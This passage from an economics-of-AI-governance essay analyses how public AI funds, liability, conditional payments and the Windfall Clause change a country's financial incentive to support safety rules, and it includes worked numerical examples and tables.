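Parts of Kalash's plan might even strengthen the motive to resist safety rules. A director with a purely financial mandate would have a duty to object to a costly delay. Kalash also suggests that governments negotiate for warrants, but a fund that held them would, like the OpenAI Foundation, gain from risks that an ordinary shareholder might refuse.

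A passive fund also gives up the public's vote. Sanders's commission would keep that vote and have to use it partly for public safety. According to the U.S. Senate summary of his bill, one of the commission's seven seats would go to an expert in AI safety. But the summary doesn't rank the commission's five goals, so commissioners who wanted to release a model early could probably find a goal that justified it. A stronger mandate would put safety first. Alternatively, the fund could be allowed to vote only to delay or stop a dangerous model, which would keep the most useful vote and give politicians fewer chances to interfere in other decisions.

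### Making owners pay for the harm

Liability works on the other side of the inequality. Suppose AI companies must compensate victims for a fraction L of the damage they cause. A stakeholder then bears part of that compensation through lower profits, as well as its usual share of the damage that nobody compensates. It backs a rule when

(s × L + h × (1 − L)) × H > s × C

If companies pay nothing for the harm they cause, a country with 10% of the profits and 4% of the harm gains from a safety rule only if the rule prevents more than $2.50 of harm for each dollar of lost profit. If companies pay for half of the harm, the threshold falls to $1.43. If they pay for all of it, the threshold is $1, the same as for the world as a whole. Full liability has this effect however large the country's profit share is. It would also make a country with a tiny share less willing to support rules that cost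 more than they save.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which Kalash mentions, goes some way towards this. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims don't have to prove the company was at fault. But damages come out of profits, so a government with a large stake would have a reason to weaken liability law too.

Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Compulsory insurance helps up to a point. If insurers charged less for well-tested models, owners would have a reason to accept testing long before any accident. But Anthropic's warning about uninsurable catastrophes suggests that insurance would work better for fraud and faulty medical advice than for the largest dangers.

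A public fund could make its recipients share the risk of AI accidents directly. It might hold back a fifth of each payment for ten years, use that money to compensate victims, and then pay out whatever was left. If an accident happened, recipients would see the money held for them shrink. But they would have to wait ten years for part of their money, which would be hard on anyone who had just lost a job.

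### Paying only those who accept the rules

Dennis and colleagues suggest tying benefits to compliance with safety protocols. This can give a recipient enough reason to accept safety rules without shrinking its stake. The government in the first example would lose $100 million a year under a safety agreement and be spared only $60 million in damage. But if it would lose its whole $1 billion a year by refusing to join, it joins, because joining leaves it with $900 million and spares it the $60 million in damage, while refusing does neither.

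But the same government would accept any further demand that cost it less than $960 million a year, even one unrelated to safety. Dennis and colleagues worry about this kind of coercion, especially once a country relies on foreign AI for public services. A treaty could limit the danger by listing the conditions in advance and letting a body that includes the recipients decide who has broken them.

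Making payments conditional on obeying safety rules protects existing rules better than future ones, because a recipient that has to obey every rule in an agreement has a reason to keep new rules out of it. The threat to stop payments also has to be believable, and a paying country may not want to carry it out if it needs the recipient's support in another dispute.

### How the Windfall Clause works

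The Windfall Clause postpones the payments until AI profits are enormous. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the original idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) define a windfall as yearly pre-tax profit of at least about 1% of world economic output. They suggest a schedule like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

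| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Paid under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would pay about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil producer Saudi Aramco had 2018 profits above the first threshold. Judging by its tax bill, Nvidia earned about $70 billion before tax in the quarter to July 2026. At that rate, its annual profit would exceed 0.2% of world output, and it would owe about $1.6 billion if it had signed. A true windfall would still require more than four times that annual profit.

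Who would receive the money is much less settled. One of three sketches in the 2020 report is an "AI for Good Fund" that would pay teams to use AI on problems such as health and infrastructure. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share control of it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, has researched a Windfall Trust that would belong to everyone on Earth and pay the most economically vulnerable people first.

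A payment this unlikely and far off gives people little reason to oppose a safety rule today. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. They estimate the present cost of that promise at about $650 million, using a discount rate of 10% a year, though a plain 10% discount over 41 years gives nearer $1 billion. Divided among 8 billion people, that is 8 to 12 cents each. Delaying the payments by six months would lower their present value by about 5%, or less than a cent per person. By contrast, a yearly dividend of $1,000 is certain enough to plan around, and recipients would notice a cut within a year.

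The motive grows quickly as the windfall gets closer. If the company had a 20% chance of starting to pay in ten years, the same promise would be worth about $47 per person, and the delay would cost each person about $2. Once payments begin, a drop in profits reduces them by a larger percentage, because the highest rate applies to the last dollars earned. A rule that cut the profits of the company in the earlier example by 10% would cut its payment by 19%, or $48 billion a year.

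Spread equally across the world's population, that loss is only $6 per person. If the money went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $360 a year and lose about $70 of it. That is a serious loss for someone living on a few dollars a day, but these people have hardly any influence over AI rules in Washington or Beijing.

The clause therefore mostly delays the problem. Companies are most likely to sign while a windfall seems remote, which is also when recipients have the least reason to protect AI profits. By the time the payments are large, AI will presumably be far more powerful and a strict rule may matter more, so the best time to pass lasting safety rules would be before the payments start.

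In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues consider giving the organisations that distribute the money part-ownership of the company, which would help them enforce the promise. They also consider basing payments on the company's market value instead of its profits. Either change could give the recipients a reason to care about the share price years before any windfall.

The clause may affect people's opinions even if they have no financial motive. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people who feel secure about their income to be less anxious about the development of AI, and see this as an advantage. But less anxious people may also demand fewer safety rules. The English share experiment suggests that such feelings can matter more than the amount of money involved. In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that signing the clause could give companies political cover for bad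 behaviour in other areas.

### A six-month delay under four designs

A hypothetical country of 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, must vote on a rule that would delay the release of new models by six months for testing. The AI companies are worth $8 trillion, a tenth of the world's stock market, and the delay would lower their value by $400 billion. It would prevent expected damage of $600 billion, of which $200 billion would fall on other companies and $400 billion directly on people. If we ignore what customers lose by waiting, the rule is worth having because the world gains $200 billion.

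The first two designs in the table each give the country a fund of $800 billion, or $10,000 per citizen, that pays out 5% a year. The last design pays each citizen a fixed $500 a year for as long as the country accepts the rule.

| Design | Change in the value of each citizen's claim | Direct damage avoided per citizen | Vote, going by money alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund of AI shares | $500 loss | $50 | Against |
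| Fund of shares in the whole market | $25 loss | $50 | For |
| Windfall Clause, still decades from paying | Less than 1 cent lost | $50 | For |
| Fixed payment on condition | None if the country accepts, all of it if the country refuses | $50 | For |

The citizens with AI shares would vote for the delay only if it spared people ten times as much direct damage. The whole-market fund loses $4 billion on its AI shares but gains $2 billion on the companies that the rule protects. Under all four designs, the private owners of the AI companies lose most of the $400 billion, so they have the same reason to lobby against the rule. Owners of other companies and people abroad gain. A developer not covered by the rule might gain the most, by winning customers during the delay.

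Liability could change the first result. If AI companies had to pay for all the damage, the delay would cost them $400 billion but save them $600 billion. The fund of AI shares would gain $250 per citizen, and the country would vote for the delay. But the $600 billion might represent a 1% chance of a $60 trillion disaster. In that case, the companies could pay at most the $8 trillion they are worth, so the delay would save them only $80 billion in expected damages. The fund would still lose $400 per citizen, and the country would vote against the delay.
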